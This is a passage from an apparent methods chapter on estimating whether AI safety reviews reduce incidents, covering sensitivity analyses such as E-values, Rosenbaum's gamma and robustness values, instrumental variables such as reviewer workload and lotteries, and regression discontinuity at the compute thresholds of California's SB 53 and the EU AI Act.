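In the careful-developer example, the observed ratio was 0.46 although reviews had no effect. Its inverse is 2.17, so the E-value is 2.17 + √(2.17 × 1.17) = 3.76. An unrecorded trait could therefore explain the whole ratio if it were 3.76 times as common among unreviewed systems as among reviewed ones and also raised the risk 3.76-fold. In this example, the developer's carelessness is strong enough to explain the ratio. Careless developers made 83.3% of the unreviewed systems and 25.0% of the reviewed ones, a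 ratio of 3.3, and their systems had five times the risk. The bounding factor is 3.3 × 5 / 7.3 = 2.27, more than the 2.17 required.

The prevalence ratio of 3.3 is below the E-value of 3.76, but the risk ratio of 5 makes up for it. Many pairs of values would be enough:

| How many times as common the trait is among unreviewed systems | Smallest increase in incident risk that could explain the result |
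|---|---|
| 2.17 or less | None is large enough |
| 2.5 | 9.8-fold |
| 3.0 | 5.2-fold |
| 3.76 | 3.76-fold |
| 5.0 | 3.1-fold |
| 10.0 | 2.5-fold |

Descriptions of the E-value often miss this trade-off. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), which has language models compute E-values and suggest possible hidden confounders, states that explaining away a ratio of 3.6 takes associations of at least 6.66 "each", but one association could be 5 if the other were 10.3.

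Analysts should also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. With 1,000 systems, the interval around 0.46 runs from 0.32 to 0.67, and the E-value for 0.67 is 2.34. A trait too weak to explain away the whole estimated effect could therefore still remove the statistical evidence that reviews have an effect.

### Limits on how far the odds of review can differ

Two other methods require an assumption only about how strongly a hidden trait affects which systems developers choose to review. They allow for the worst possible relationship between that trait and incidents.

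The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's parameter *gamma* (Γ) is the largest factor by which the odds of review can differ between two systems with the same recorded traits. It applies to matched pairs, each with one reviewed and one unreviewed system. In the worked example, the odds of review are 300 to 100 for high-hazard systems and 100 to 500 for low-hazard ones, so gamma is 3 / 0.2 = 15.

*Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (Frazier, Heng and Zhou, 2026) describes how analysts choose a value of gamma, find the largest p-value that a confounder of that strength could produce, and raise gamma until the result is no longer significant.

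Suppose an analyst of the careful-developer example pairs each of the 400 reviewed systems with a random unreviewed one. In about 90 pairs, exactly one system has an incident, and in 64 of these it is the unreviewed system. If reviews had no effect and gamma were 1, each of the 90 incidents would be equally likely to fall on either system, and a split this uneven would be very rare (p < 0.001). With a gamma of 1.6, selection alone could put up to 1.6 / 2.6 = 62% of the incidents on unreviewed systems, and the largest possible p-value is about 0.04. At 1.7 it is about 0.07. The result is therefore sure to be significant at the 5% level only up to a gamma of about 1.6, but the real gamma in this example is also 15.

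A gamma of 15 overstates the damage, because the method assumes that the hidden trait predicts incidents almost perfectly. If the trait changes the odds of review by a factor of $a$, and the odds that a given system in a pair is the one with the incident by a factor of $b$, the equivalent gamma is $(ab+1)/(a+b)$. Here $a$ is 15 and $b$ is 6, so the equivalent gamma is 4.3, which is still far more than 1.6.

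The *marginal sensitivity model* uses a parameter called *lambda* (Λ) to limit how many times higher or lower a system's true odds of review can be than the average odds for systems with the same recorded traits. With no recorded traits, the average odds in the worked example are 400 to 600, or 0.67. High-hazard systems have odds of 3, which is 4.5 times the average. Low-hazard systems have odds of 0.2, and the average is 3.3 times that. Lambda has to cover the larger ratio, so it is 4.5.

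An analyst can turn lambda into bounds through inverse-probability weighting. Without recorded traits, each reviewed system has a weight of 1,000 / 400 = 2.5. A lambda of 4.5 allows its true weight to be anywhere from 1.33 to 7.75. In the worst case, all 32 systems with incidents have the largest weight, which gives 32 × 7.75 = 248 incidents under universal review. The other reviewed systems then have smaller weights, so that the total still represents 1,000 systems. Similar calculations for the best case and for the unreviewed systems give these ranges:

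| Lambda | Lowest average effect | Highest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| 1.5 | −1.6 | +4.6 |
| 2 | −3.7 | +7.5 |
| 3 | −7.2 | +12.7 |
| 4.5 | −11.7 | +20.2 |
| No limit | −40.8 | +59.2 |

The range includes zero once lambda reaches 1.2 and includes the true effect of −5.2 once lambda reaches 2.4. With no limit on lambda, the method gives Manski's bounds.

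Better records can raise lambda. If the analyst also has a risk tier that is correct for 80% of systems, lambda rises to 9. This happens because some high-hazard systems are wrongly placed in the low tier, where the average odds of review are 140 to 420, or 1/3. Those systems' own odds are 3, which is nine times the average.

A single limit for all systems is also unrealistic if some of them were almost certain to be reviewed. If one alarming test result always leads to a review, the odds of review are infinite and no finite lambda is large enough. Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, address this by applying the limit to only part of each group, such as 95% of the reviewed systems. The rest can have any amount of hidden confounding, including a chance of review of 0 or 1. Their method estimates an average effect that gives most weight to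 systems whose chance of review was near one half, so it provides little information about frontier models that developers always review.

### The robustness value

For linear regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett measure a hidden confounder by the share of variation it explains. Their *robustness value* is the share that it would have to explain, both in which systems received reviews and in which had incidents, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. Both shares refer to the variation left over after adjustment. If $t$ is the t-statistic for the effect of review, $df$ the degrees of freedom, and $f=|t|/\sqrt{df}$, then

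$$\text{robustness value}=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

In the careful-developer example, the robustness value is 12.6%. The developers' carefulness explains only 3.5% of the remaining variation in incidents, but it accounts for the whole apparent effect because it also explains 34% of the variation in reviews. Because incidents are rare, even a trait that multiplies the risk by five explains little of the variation in them. An analyst should therefore not dismiss a confounder just because the share of variation in incidents it explains is below the robustness value.

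It may also be more useful to ask how strong an unrecorded reason must be to shrink an effect below a practical threshold than to ask what would reduce it to zero. *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026), which describes software for comparing these methods, uses a study of seriously ill patients. Those who received a heart catheter had 6.3 more deaths per 100 than similar patients who did not. A hidden trait present in 40% of the catheter patients and 20% of the others would have to multiply the odds of death by 6.37 to remove the difference, but only by 3.39 to reduce it to 2 deaths per 100, Hait's illustrative threshold.

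A regulator might consider reviews worth paying for only if they lowered the risk by at least 2 points. In the careful-developer example, the share of systems from careless developers differs by 58.3 points between the two groups. By the formula for selection bias, carelessness would have to raise the risk by 16.0 points to explain the whole difference of 9.3 points, but only by 12.6 points to bring the benefit down to 2 points.

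### The simplest version and its record

Zhang and Small (2026) recommend a method in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that needs only a published confidence interval. The reader takes the end of the interval closest to "no effect" and asks whether the two groups could have differed by that much without the treatment. The reader therefore judges the size of the selection bias directly, without guessing $q$ and $k$ separately.

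In the careful-developer example, the interval for the difference in risk runs from −13.4 to −5.3 points. To doubt the result, a reader would have to believe that reviewed systems would have been at least 5.3 points safer than the others even without reviews, which is true in this example because they would have been 9.3 points safer.

Zhang and Small apply the method to four well-known studies:

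| Question | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Hidden difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does caffeine in pregnancy cause low birth weight? | Risk ratio 2.3 (1.1 to 5.2) | 1.1 times the risk |
| Does losing a spouse or child in a car crash cause depression years later? | 31% against 10% (difference of 6 to 41 points) | 6 points |
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Risk ratio 9.17 (5.04 to 18.28) | 5 times the risk |
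| Does vitamin C prolong the lives of cancer patients? | 160 days longer (100 to 220) | 100 days |

The caffeine result was fragile, and the unmeasured difference might have been something like cocaine use. In a later trial, pregnant women who switched to decaffeinated coffee had no fewer babies with low birth weight, although the trial did not address exactly the same question.

The smoking result was robust to the genetic explanation Fisher had suspected. Researchers later found genetic variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, but people with two copies had about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer at the same level of smoking, far too little to explain a nine-fold risk.

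The vitamin C result was wrong, although it too had looked robust. The researchers had matched patients on age, sex and type of tumour, but not on disease stage. An official at the US National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had classed the vitamin C patients as terminally ill much earlier than the matched patients. Several randomised trials then found no benefit.

Zhang and Small find the car-crash result more convincing than the caffeine one, although 6 points is not a large difference. The crash study included only drivers who were not to blame, and being hit by someone else is close to random. The four cases show that the size of an effect means little until the reader knows how the treatment came about and which causes the researchers measured. Someone comparing AI systems without data on their hazard levels is in much the same position as the vitamin C researchers, because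 the most important cause of the outcome is unmeasured. The four cases are famous successes and failures, so they do not show how often the method leads readers to the right answer.

### Calibration against recorded traits

To judge whether a hidden trait could be strong enough to change the result, analysts often compare it with the traits they did record. They usually pretend one recorded trait is missing, measure how strongly it is related to treatment and outcome, and assume the hidden trait is no stronger.

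Zhang and Small illustrate a version for linear regression with a study in which women who had lost a sibling when young had 0.52 fewer years of education than other women. A critic might suspect that some of the siblings who died were disabled, which could also have affected the surviving sister's schooling. The researchers had no data on disability, but they knew whether the mother had given birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years. A yes-or-no trait cannot bias the estimate by more than its own effect on the outcome, so if a sibling's disability affects schooling no more than a teenage birth does, it cannot explain the whole 0.52-year gap. The argument is less secure after allowing for sampling error, since the effect of a teenage birth could be as large as 0.38 years and the effect of a sibling's death as small as 0.34.

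Hait makes a similar comparison for the heart-catheter study. The recorded yes-or-no traits multiplied the odds of death by between 0.7 and 1.4, far from the 3.39 required. Hait calls the comparison informal, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* says its author knows of no formal justification for this kind of calibration.

The worked example shows how it can fail. Suppose the analyst adjusts for the 80% risk tier and assumes that any remaining hidden trait is no stronger than the tier. A high tier is 65% / 30% = 2.17 times as common among reviewed systems as among unreviewed ones, and it multiplies the incident risk by up to 2.33. A hidden trait this strong has a bounding factor of 1.44. Dividing the ratio within each tier by this factor gives a true ratio of at least 0.84 / 1.44 = 0.58 in the high tier and 1.14 / 1.44 = 0.79 in the low tier. The true ratio is 0.50 in both, so the analyst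 would wrongly rule it out. The tier measures the real hazard imprecisely, so it is a poor guide to the hazard's strength.

This problem is probably common with AI systems, because the traits outsiders can record may be much weaker than the test results and staff concerns developers used to decide which systems to review.

An analyst with good data on the hidden trait could still calculate the wrong bound. Porotsky (2026), in *Inverse Confounding Analysis*, warns against using the overall association between a trait and the outcome in the bounding factor, which requires the association within the treated or untreated group. In the worked example, 12.5% of all high-hazard systems had an incident, against 3.7% of low-hazard ones, a ratio of 3.4. Within each review group the ratio is 5. The overall ratio is lower because developers mostly reviewed high-hazard systems, and the reviews reduced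 those systems' incidents. Using 3.4 instead of 5 lowers the bounding factor from 2.65 to 2.22 and raises the lowest possible risk ratio from 0.45 to 0.54, which wrongly rules out the true ratio of 0.50.

Porotsky also points out that the bounding factor can show that a confounder is too weak to explain a result, but not that the confounder does explain it. Porotsky's method finds every combination of risks that fits what the analyst knows. Suppose that in the worked example, one dataset recorded hazard and reviews, another recorded hazard and incidents, and none recorded all three. The risk ratio would have to lie between 0.43 and 0.91, so the analyst could conclude that reviews help, even though they couldn't compare reviewed and unreviewed systems at the same hazard level.

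### Criticisms of the E-value

Critics object that the E-value adds no information because it is calculated from the risk ratio alone. *A First Course in Causal Inference* partly agrees but argues that the E-value is useful because it gives how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the observed association.

A more serious complaint is that the E-value does not indicate whether such a confounder is plausible. It can even be higher for weaker studies. Ren and colleagues' raw ratio of recall rates for AI medical devices was 0.33, which has an E-value of 5.4. After adjustment, the ratio was about 0.75, with an E-value of 2.0. The raw comparison appears more robust because it still includes the confounding that the adjustment removed.

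Many researchers also use the E-value mechanically. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis*, a study of cannabis and cancer rates, treats an E-value of 1.25 as the threshold for a potentially causal effect, even though a risk ratio of only 1.05 gives an E-value above that.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, respond to a survey by Blum and colleagues, which found that of 87 articles with E-values, only 34 named a specific confounder that the researchers had been unable to measure, and 33 gave no E-value for the confidence interval. They agree that these omissions are poor practice. They say they never proposed cut-offs, because a large E-value in one field may be small in another. They add that if several important confounders are missing, even a large E-value offers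 little evidence of an effect, and the data are probably unsuitable for the question.

VanderWeele and Mathur also defend the E-value by noting that, in the same survey, 52 of 69 similar articles without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study of cause and effect, because researchers may report E-values mainly when the values are large.

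### Probabilities instead of thresholds

Two papers from 2026 try to estimate how likely it is that a confounder is strong enough to explain away an observed association. In *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, Costa (2026) starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the amount of hidden bias, and updates it with the observed result. Across 11 published associations, the probability that confounding exceeded the E-value ranged from about 0.4%, for an E-value of 4.25, to more than 50% for some of the smallest E-values.

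These probabilities are probably too low. Costa models the total distortion of the risk ratio but compares it with the E-value, which applies to each of the two associations behind that distortion. An E-value of 4.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.4, so a total distortion of 2.4 would be enough to explain the result. Under Costa's main prior, the probability of a distortion above 4.25 is 0.4%, but the probability of one above 2.4 is 8%.

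The choice of prior matters even more. In the careful-developer example, selection would have to distort the ratio by a factor of 2.17 to explain the result. The probability of this is 0.2%, 12% or 44% under the three priors that Costa considers. The prior has this much influence because, as Costa acknowledges, the data cannot separate the true effect from the bias.

Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) build their priors from real data in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*. They argue that worst-case analyses often rest on changes that rarely happen, such as a population's income rising while its education falls. For a study of diabetes treatments, they used medical databases and earlier research to estimate which departures from the assumptions were realistic. No comparable source exists for AI developers' reasons for choosing systems to review,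 so a prior for AI would currently rest on expert judgement. Records from even a few developers of why each system was or was not reviewed would help.

Sensitivity analysis is harder when a review might affect several kinds of incident. Frazier and colleagues point out that one hidden trait may be strongly related to one outcome and weakly to another, and that different outcomes may have different hidden causes. For example, a weakness in handling private data may make leaks much more likely without affecting whether an AI agent deletes files. Frazier and colleagues show that using a single gamma for all outcomes can make a conclusion look more robust than it is, so an analyst who studies both leaks and deletions should allow for a different amount of confounding in each.

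### Use with AI incident data

To study whether more automation makes harm more likely, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds and E-values to AI incident databases, which they note mostly capture highly visible events. Their bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, although they give no formula for the width. They present the E-value as a complement to the bounds, but it measures only confounding and doesn't address missing reports. A low detection rate among reviewed systems could produce a low risk ratio, and therefore a large E-value, without any confounder.

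Srivastava and Sah do not apply either method to real incidents. They call for future tests that use at least 500 incidents from several industries, experts to code the level of automation, and data on how many systems were in use.

The records of AI medical devices are good enough for a first sensitivity analysis. In Lee and colleagues' data, devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Manufacturers recalled only 6% of the devices, and according to the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, an odds ratio can replace a risk ratio in the E-value formula when the outcome occurs in fewer than 15% of cases. The E-value is 5.0 for the estimate and 2.6 for the lower end of the interval.

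Ren and colleagues' figures suggest hardware as one trait to compare this with. Devices that combined software with hardware were recalled 5.8 times as often as standalone software. Lee and colleagues' adjustment may capture only part of this difference. If hardware products were still 4.5 times as common among the devices without validation after the adjustment, they could explain the whole estimate. A ratio of 1.8 could bring the lower end of the interval down to 1. Researchers could check this by counting the hardware products in each group.

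## Instrumental variables and legal thresholds

An analyst can look for systems whose review depended on something other than developers' hidden reasons, instead of judging how much those reasons could distort a comparison. An *instrument* is something that changes the chance of a review but is otherwise unrelated to incidents, such as whether an evaluator has a free week. If systems launched in free weeks are otherwise just as dangerous as the rest but have fewer incidents, the extra reviews are the likely cause.

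### The four conditions

The variable $Z$ is 1 for a system that launches when reviewers are free and 0 for one that launches when they are busy. $R_1$ is 1 if the developer would review the system in a free period, and $R_0$ is 1 if the developer would review it in a busy period. An instrument must meet four conditions.

- *Relevance*. Developers review more systems when reviewers are free.
- *As-good-as-random assignment*. Free and busy periods see the same mix of systems. Formally, $Z$ is independent of $Y(1)$, $Y(0)$, $R_1$ and $R_0$.
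- *Exclusion*. Free reviewers affect incidents only by changing whether a system gets a review.
- *Monotonicity*, $R_1\ge R_0$. No system misses a review because reviewers are free.

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that these conditions identify a local average treatment effect. Analysts can confirm only relevance from the records. They have to argue for the other three conditions from what they know about how reviews come about, although later researchers have devised tests that detect some violations.

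### The Wald ratio

The values of $R_1$ and $R_0$ divide systems into four groups, whose usual names come from a 1996 paper by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin. Developers review *always-takers* in both periods and *never-takers* in neither. They review *compliers* only when reviewers are free, and *defiers* only when reviewers are busy.

Moving a system from a busy period to a free one changes its outcome only if it changes whether the system gets a review. With random assignment and exclusion, the difference in incident risk between the two periods is therefore

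$$E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]=E\big[(R_1-R_0)\{Y(1)-Y(0)\}\big].$$

The term $R_1-R_0$ is 1 for compliers, 0 for always-takers and never-takers, and −1 for defiers. Monotonicity rules out defiers, so the right-hand side is the share of compliers multiplied by their average effect. The share of compliers is the difference in review rates between the two periods. Dividing by it gives the *Wald ratio*:

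$$\text{effect on compliers}=\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[R\mid Z=1]-E[R\mid Z=0]}.$$

Without monotonicity, the effects on defiers count with a minus sign. Imbens and Angrist show that the difference in outcomes can then be zero or have the wrong sign even if the treatment helps everyone.

### Reviewer capacity in the worked example

Suppose half of the 1,000 systems launch when reviewers are free and half when they are busy, and that chance alone decides which.

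| | Reviewers free | Reviewers busy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems launched | 500 | 500 | |
| Systems reviewed | 275 (55%) | 125 (25%) | +30 points |
| Incidents (expected) | 32.5 (6.5%) | 39.5 (7.9%) | −1.4 points |

The totals are still 400 reviews and 72 incidents. The Wald ratio is −1.4 / 0.30 = −4.7 percentage points, so the analyst would correctly conclude that reviews reduce incidents, without knowing any system's hazard level. The plain comparison of reviewed and unreviewed systems gave +1.3 percentage points.

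The figure of −4.7 is neither the average effect (−5.2) nor the effect on the reviewed (−8.0). Someone who knew the hazard levels could see why:

| Group | Systems | High-hazard systems among them | Effect of a review (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 250 | 250 | −10.0 |
| Compliers | 300 | 100 | −4.7 |
| Never-takers | 450 | 50 | −2.9 |
| All systems | 1,000 | 400 | −5.2 |

The developers review their most worrying systems even in busy periods, so the instrument provides no information about the reviews that prevent the most incidents. The complier effect is the right figure for a company deciding whether to hire more reviewers, provided the new staff would review the systems that now go unreviewed in busy periods. It would overstate the benefit of a law that made developers review the never-takers.

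An analyst can describe the compliers as a group even though, as critics of instruments object, nobody can say which systems they are. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method, which is to recalculate the Wald ratio with a new outcome variable. To find the compliers' risk with a review, the analyst counts only incidents in reviewed systems. These occur in 3.9% of all launches in free periods and 2.5% in busy periods, so the risk is (3.9 − 2.5) / 0.30 = 4.7%. Incidents in unreviewed systems occur in 2.6% of all launches in free periods and 5.4% in busy periods, so the compliers' risk without a review is (5.4 − 2.6) / 0.30 = 9.3%. The risk ratio is 0.5, which is the true value.

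The same calculation works for recorded traits. Using the risk tier that is correct for 80% of systems, the analyst would find 40% of compliers in the high tier, compared with 44% of all systems.

### Small direct effects and large samples

A small violation of exclusion can cause a large error, because the analyst divides its effect on the incident rate by the share of compliers. Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that exclusion often fails among always-takers and never-takers, whose treatment the instrument is supposed to leave unchanged. Busy reviewers could cause this problem if they still review the always-takers but rush, and so remove only 40% of the risk instead of 50%. The risk for those systems in busy periods would then be 12% instead of 10%, which would add 2.5 incidents to the 500 launches in those periods, or 0.5 points. The estimate would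 become −1.9 / 0.30 = −6.3, a shift of 1.7 points. If developers instead took extra care when they knew reviewers were busy, and this lowered the risk by 0.5 points, the estimate would be −3.0.

Defiers cause a similar error. When reviewers are busy, a manager might start ranking systems by danger and choose some for review that nobody would have reviewed in a quiet week. If the 50 high-hazard never-takers became defiers in this way, the busy period would have a review rate of 30% and an incident rate of 7.4%. The estimate would be −0.9 / 0.25 = −3.6 percentage points, although the effect on compliers would still be −4.7.

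Even with a perfect instrument, an analyst would need about 10,700 systems for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.4-point difference at the 5% significance level. A randomised trial in which developers reviewed every system assigned to review, and no others, would need about 830. With only 1,000 systems, the 95% confidence interval around −4.7 runs from −15.4 to +6.1 points, so it doesn't rule out that reviews are harmful.

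### Reviewer workload

The instruments for AI safety reviews (workload, the choice of reviewer, deadlines and lotteries) are proposals. Workload is attractive because evaluators are scarce. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its powers were about to take effect. An investigation of one company could easily leave the unit with little time for another company's model.

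The main threat is that busy periods may not be random. If competing developers release their most capable models in the same few weeks, reviewers will be busiest when the systems are most dangerous. Suppose that reviews in the worked example had no effect, but the share of high-hazard systems was about nine percentage points higher among busy-period launches. The incident rates would still differ by 1.4 points, and the analyst would again estimate an effect of −4.7 points.

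Recorded traits offer only a partial check. A nine-point gap in true hazard would appear as a gap of about five points in the 80% risk tier, and a sample of 1,000 systems may be too small to detect that. Workload with an outside cause, such as illness among the evaluators or an emergency at an unrelated company, would be safer to use. Developers can also undo the randomness by delaying a launch until a reviewer is free, so the analyst should use the planned launch date if the company recorded it.

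Workload also changes for many systems at once, so 20 products launched in the same busy week amount to one random event instead of 20. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise calculating standard errors at the level of random assignment, which here is the week. The figure of 10,700 systems applies only if each system is randomly assigned separately, so a real study would probably need more.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

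When an office assigns cases without regard to their content, chance determines whether a case goes to a strict official or a lenient one. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use this chance assignment as an instrument, on subjects including bail, patents and foster care. They cite a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received convicted defendants at random. Imprisonment rates ranged from 33.6% for the most lenient judge to 57.7% for the harshest.

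An AI version would need a pool of reviewers who each decide whether a system should have a full red-team exercise. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues set out the steps of such a study and illustrate them with 32,514 first-time patent applications from US startups.

1. *Find out how the office assigns cases.* Many groups of patent examiners share out applications by the last digit of the serial number. The luck operates only within a group, so the analyst compares applications from the same group and year. For AI, this could mean comparing only coding agents that the same team received in the same quarter.
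2. *Check that strict and lenient reviewers received similar cases.* Seven of the eight traits examined in the patent data showed no significant difference at the 5% level.
3. *Measure each reviewer's strictness without the case in question.* If a reviewer handles ten systems, each one makes up a tenth of that reviewer's record. A hidden danger that prompted a review would then also make the reviewer look stricter, and the original selection bias would creep back in. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator called UJIVE, which leaves out each case in turn and handles the comparison groups correctly.
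4. *Look for other ways in which reviewers affect the outcome.* Some patent examiners may work faster than others, and a quick decision could help a startup whatever the decision is. The analyst can test for this by using months under review as the outcome.

The third step made a clear difference in the patent data. Two-stage least squares, the common method, gave estimates between those of UJIVE and a plain regression. Its standard errors were a quarter to a third the size of UJIVE's, which made biased results look precise.

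The exclusion restriction is hard to defend for AI reviewers, because a strict reviewer may order tests but also suggest repairs, delay the launch or insist on better logs. Better logs would change how many incidents the company detects. Chyn and colleagues warn that when officials affect outcomes in several ways, the method generally fails unless strong extra assumptions hold.

Monotonicity is doubtful too. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Monotonicity requires the more generous official to accept everyone the other accepts, which is unlikely if admission depends on several criteria. Similarly, an AI reviewer who worries most about privacy might order more reviews overall than one who worries most about cyber-attacks, but still pass a hacking tool that the other would have stopped. Differences in skill can also violate monotonicity,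 since a less skilled reviewer may miss a danger that a more lenient colleague would notice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency.

A weaker condition, which *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019) calls *average monotonicity*, may be enough. For AI, it would require that, for each system, the reviewers who would order a full review are stricter on average than those who would not. The privacy expert could then disagree with some colleagues about the hacking tool without biasing the estimate. Some evidence also suggests that violations matter little in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of court cases heard by several judges, which reveal how each judge would have decided. The disagreements in that study were too mild to cause substantial bias.

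Analysts can test the assumptions indirectly. If two reviewers order full reviews equally often and monotonicity holds, they would choose the same systems, so the systems assigned to each reviewer should have the same average incident rate. A clear difference means at least one assumption is wrong. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) develops a more powerful test and applies it to existing court data. The test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession cases, so random assignment to judges doesn't guarantee a valid instrument.

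Outside evaluations of AI systems are a poor setting for this method because developers can influence who tests their models. A large developer's internal safety team is a more promising setting, because the company could randomly assign systems to qualified reviewers at almost no cost and record every decision.

### Staggered legal deadlines

A law that applies to some systems before others may cause developers to review the first group earlier. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the EU's staggered dates. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the EU could not fine their developers for the first year. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk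 dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

For eight months, a hiring tool will therefore have duties that AI inside a regulated product does not. These products are very different, so a simple comparison of their incident rates would not meet the condition of random assignment. An analyst would have to compare how each group's rate changes over time.

Developers also know the dates in advance. Some will prepare early, which shrinks the difference in review rates, and others may rush to launch risky products before the deadline. Systems launched just before the date could then be more dangerous than those launched just after it, which would make reviews look more effective than they are. An unexpected postponement is more useful, because developers who had already paid for reviews may go ahead while others cancel. But that choice depends on how careful each developer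 is, so the instrument has to be the change of date.

Exclusion is also a problem because most of the AI Act's rules started to apply on the same day, 2 August 2026. An analyst could not easily separate the effect of reviews from the effects of other duties that began then.

### Lotteries

If an evaluator receives 60 requests but has time to review only 20 systems, it could choose the 20 by lottery. A government could select systems for inspection at random, as some workplace inspectors do with firms. Both methods guarantee random assignment, which the other instruments cannot do.

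Random assignment does not guarantee exclusion, as Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) points out in a lecture on the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War. Men with unlucky numbers were more likely to serve, but some stayed in college to avoid the draft, and education could also affect their later lives. Likewise, a developer who wins a free review might repair obvious faults before the evaluators arrive. Whether to count those repairs as an effect of the review depends on the decision the analyst wants to inform. A developer who loses might cancel the launch, which removes the system from the data, or add a filter to make up for the missing review.

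Some winners will decline the review and some losers will pay for one elsewhere, so a lottery normally gives the effect on compliers. If losers cannot get a review any other way, there are no always-takers and, as Imbens and Angrist note, the Wald ratio gives the effect on the reviewed.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new California law, SB 813, that creates a class of government-approved auditors. Audits are voluntary, but a court may take them into account if someone sues the company over harm. The criteria for approving auditors are due by 1 May 2027. If the state offered to pay for some audits and chose the recipients by lottery, it could measure the effect of an audit without forcing any company to have one.

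### Regression discontinuity at a legal threshold

Some laws apply only to AI models above a certain size. Two models just above and just below the line should be almost equally dangerous, but only one has to meet the legal duties. A *regression discontinuity* study compares them. Let $C$ be the computing power used to train a model and $c$ the legal cutoff. The estimate is

$$\frac{\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid C=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid C=x]}{\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[R\mid C=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[R\mid C=x]}.$$

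The estimated effect of a review is the jump in incident risk at the cutoff divided by the jump in the chance of a review. This is the Wald ratio with "just above the cutoff" as the instrument. Analysts fit a line or curve to the models on each side and measure the gap between the two at the cutoff. They have to assume that, without the law, risk would change smoothly as models grow. The result applies only to models near the cutoff.

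| Rule | Cutoff | Examples of duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, frontier developers | More than $10^{26}$ training operations | A short transparency report |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A published safety framework and a transparency report for each released model |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | More than $10^{25}$ training operations | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |

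The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives California's definitions and the department's deadline for recommending any updates, 1 January 2027. The EU's threshold allows for exceptions. Under the 2024 text, a developer could argue that a model above the threshold did not pose the risks the law was meant to address, and the European Commission could also add models below it.

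California's cutoff may hardly change the chance of a review. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California law did not require an audit as of November 2026, according to Moses, although the governor had asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification. Many large developers were also testing their models before the law existed. If 90% of models just below the line and 95% of those just above it had a review, the analyst would divide the jump in incidents by only 0.05. The EU's cutoff is more useful because the law requires testing above it. But the Commission gained its powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines only in August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* (Stan, 2026).

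### Too few models near the line

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI of about ten models at or above $10^{26}$ operations by 2026. Suppose five models were just above the threshold and five just below, and that the law halved the yearly risk from 10.4% to 5.2%. The expected number of incidents per year would be 0.3 above the threshold and 0.5 below it, so most years would show no difference. SB 53 also concerns harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are far rarer than the incidents in this example.

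The EU's compute cutoff is ten times lower, so more models are probably close to it. But these models are smaller than the latest frontier models, so an estimate for them may not apply well to the models that worry regulators most. Under California's revenue cutoff, all of a company's frontier models gain the extra duties together when its revenue passes $500 million. A study using this cutoff would have to compare companies, and few companies with revenue near that level are likely to be training models this large.

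### Developers who stay below the line

A developer can choose how much computing power to use in training a model. The total that California compares with its threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for companies, says that once a model has made its developer subject to the law, the duties for that model remain even if later computing use falls below the threshold. A developer that wants to avoid these duties therefore has to stop training before the total crosses the threshold.

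If careless developers stay just below the threshold and careful ones go past it, the models on either side are no longer comparable. In the earlier example, reviews had no effect, and the yearly incident risk was 4% for careful developers and 20% for careless ones. If every model just above the threshold came from a careful developer and every model just below it from a careless one, incident risk would drop by 16 percentage points at the threshold, and an analyst would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the law.

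Analysts usually check whether developers are avoiding a legal threshold by counting the models on each side of it. A cluster just below the threshold suggests avoidance, but ten models are too few to reveal one. Analysts also may not know which side of the threshold a model is on.

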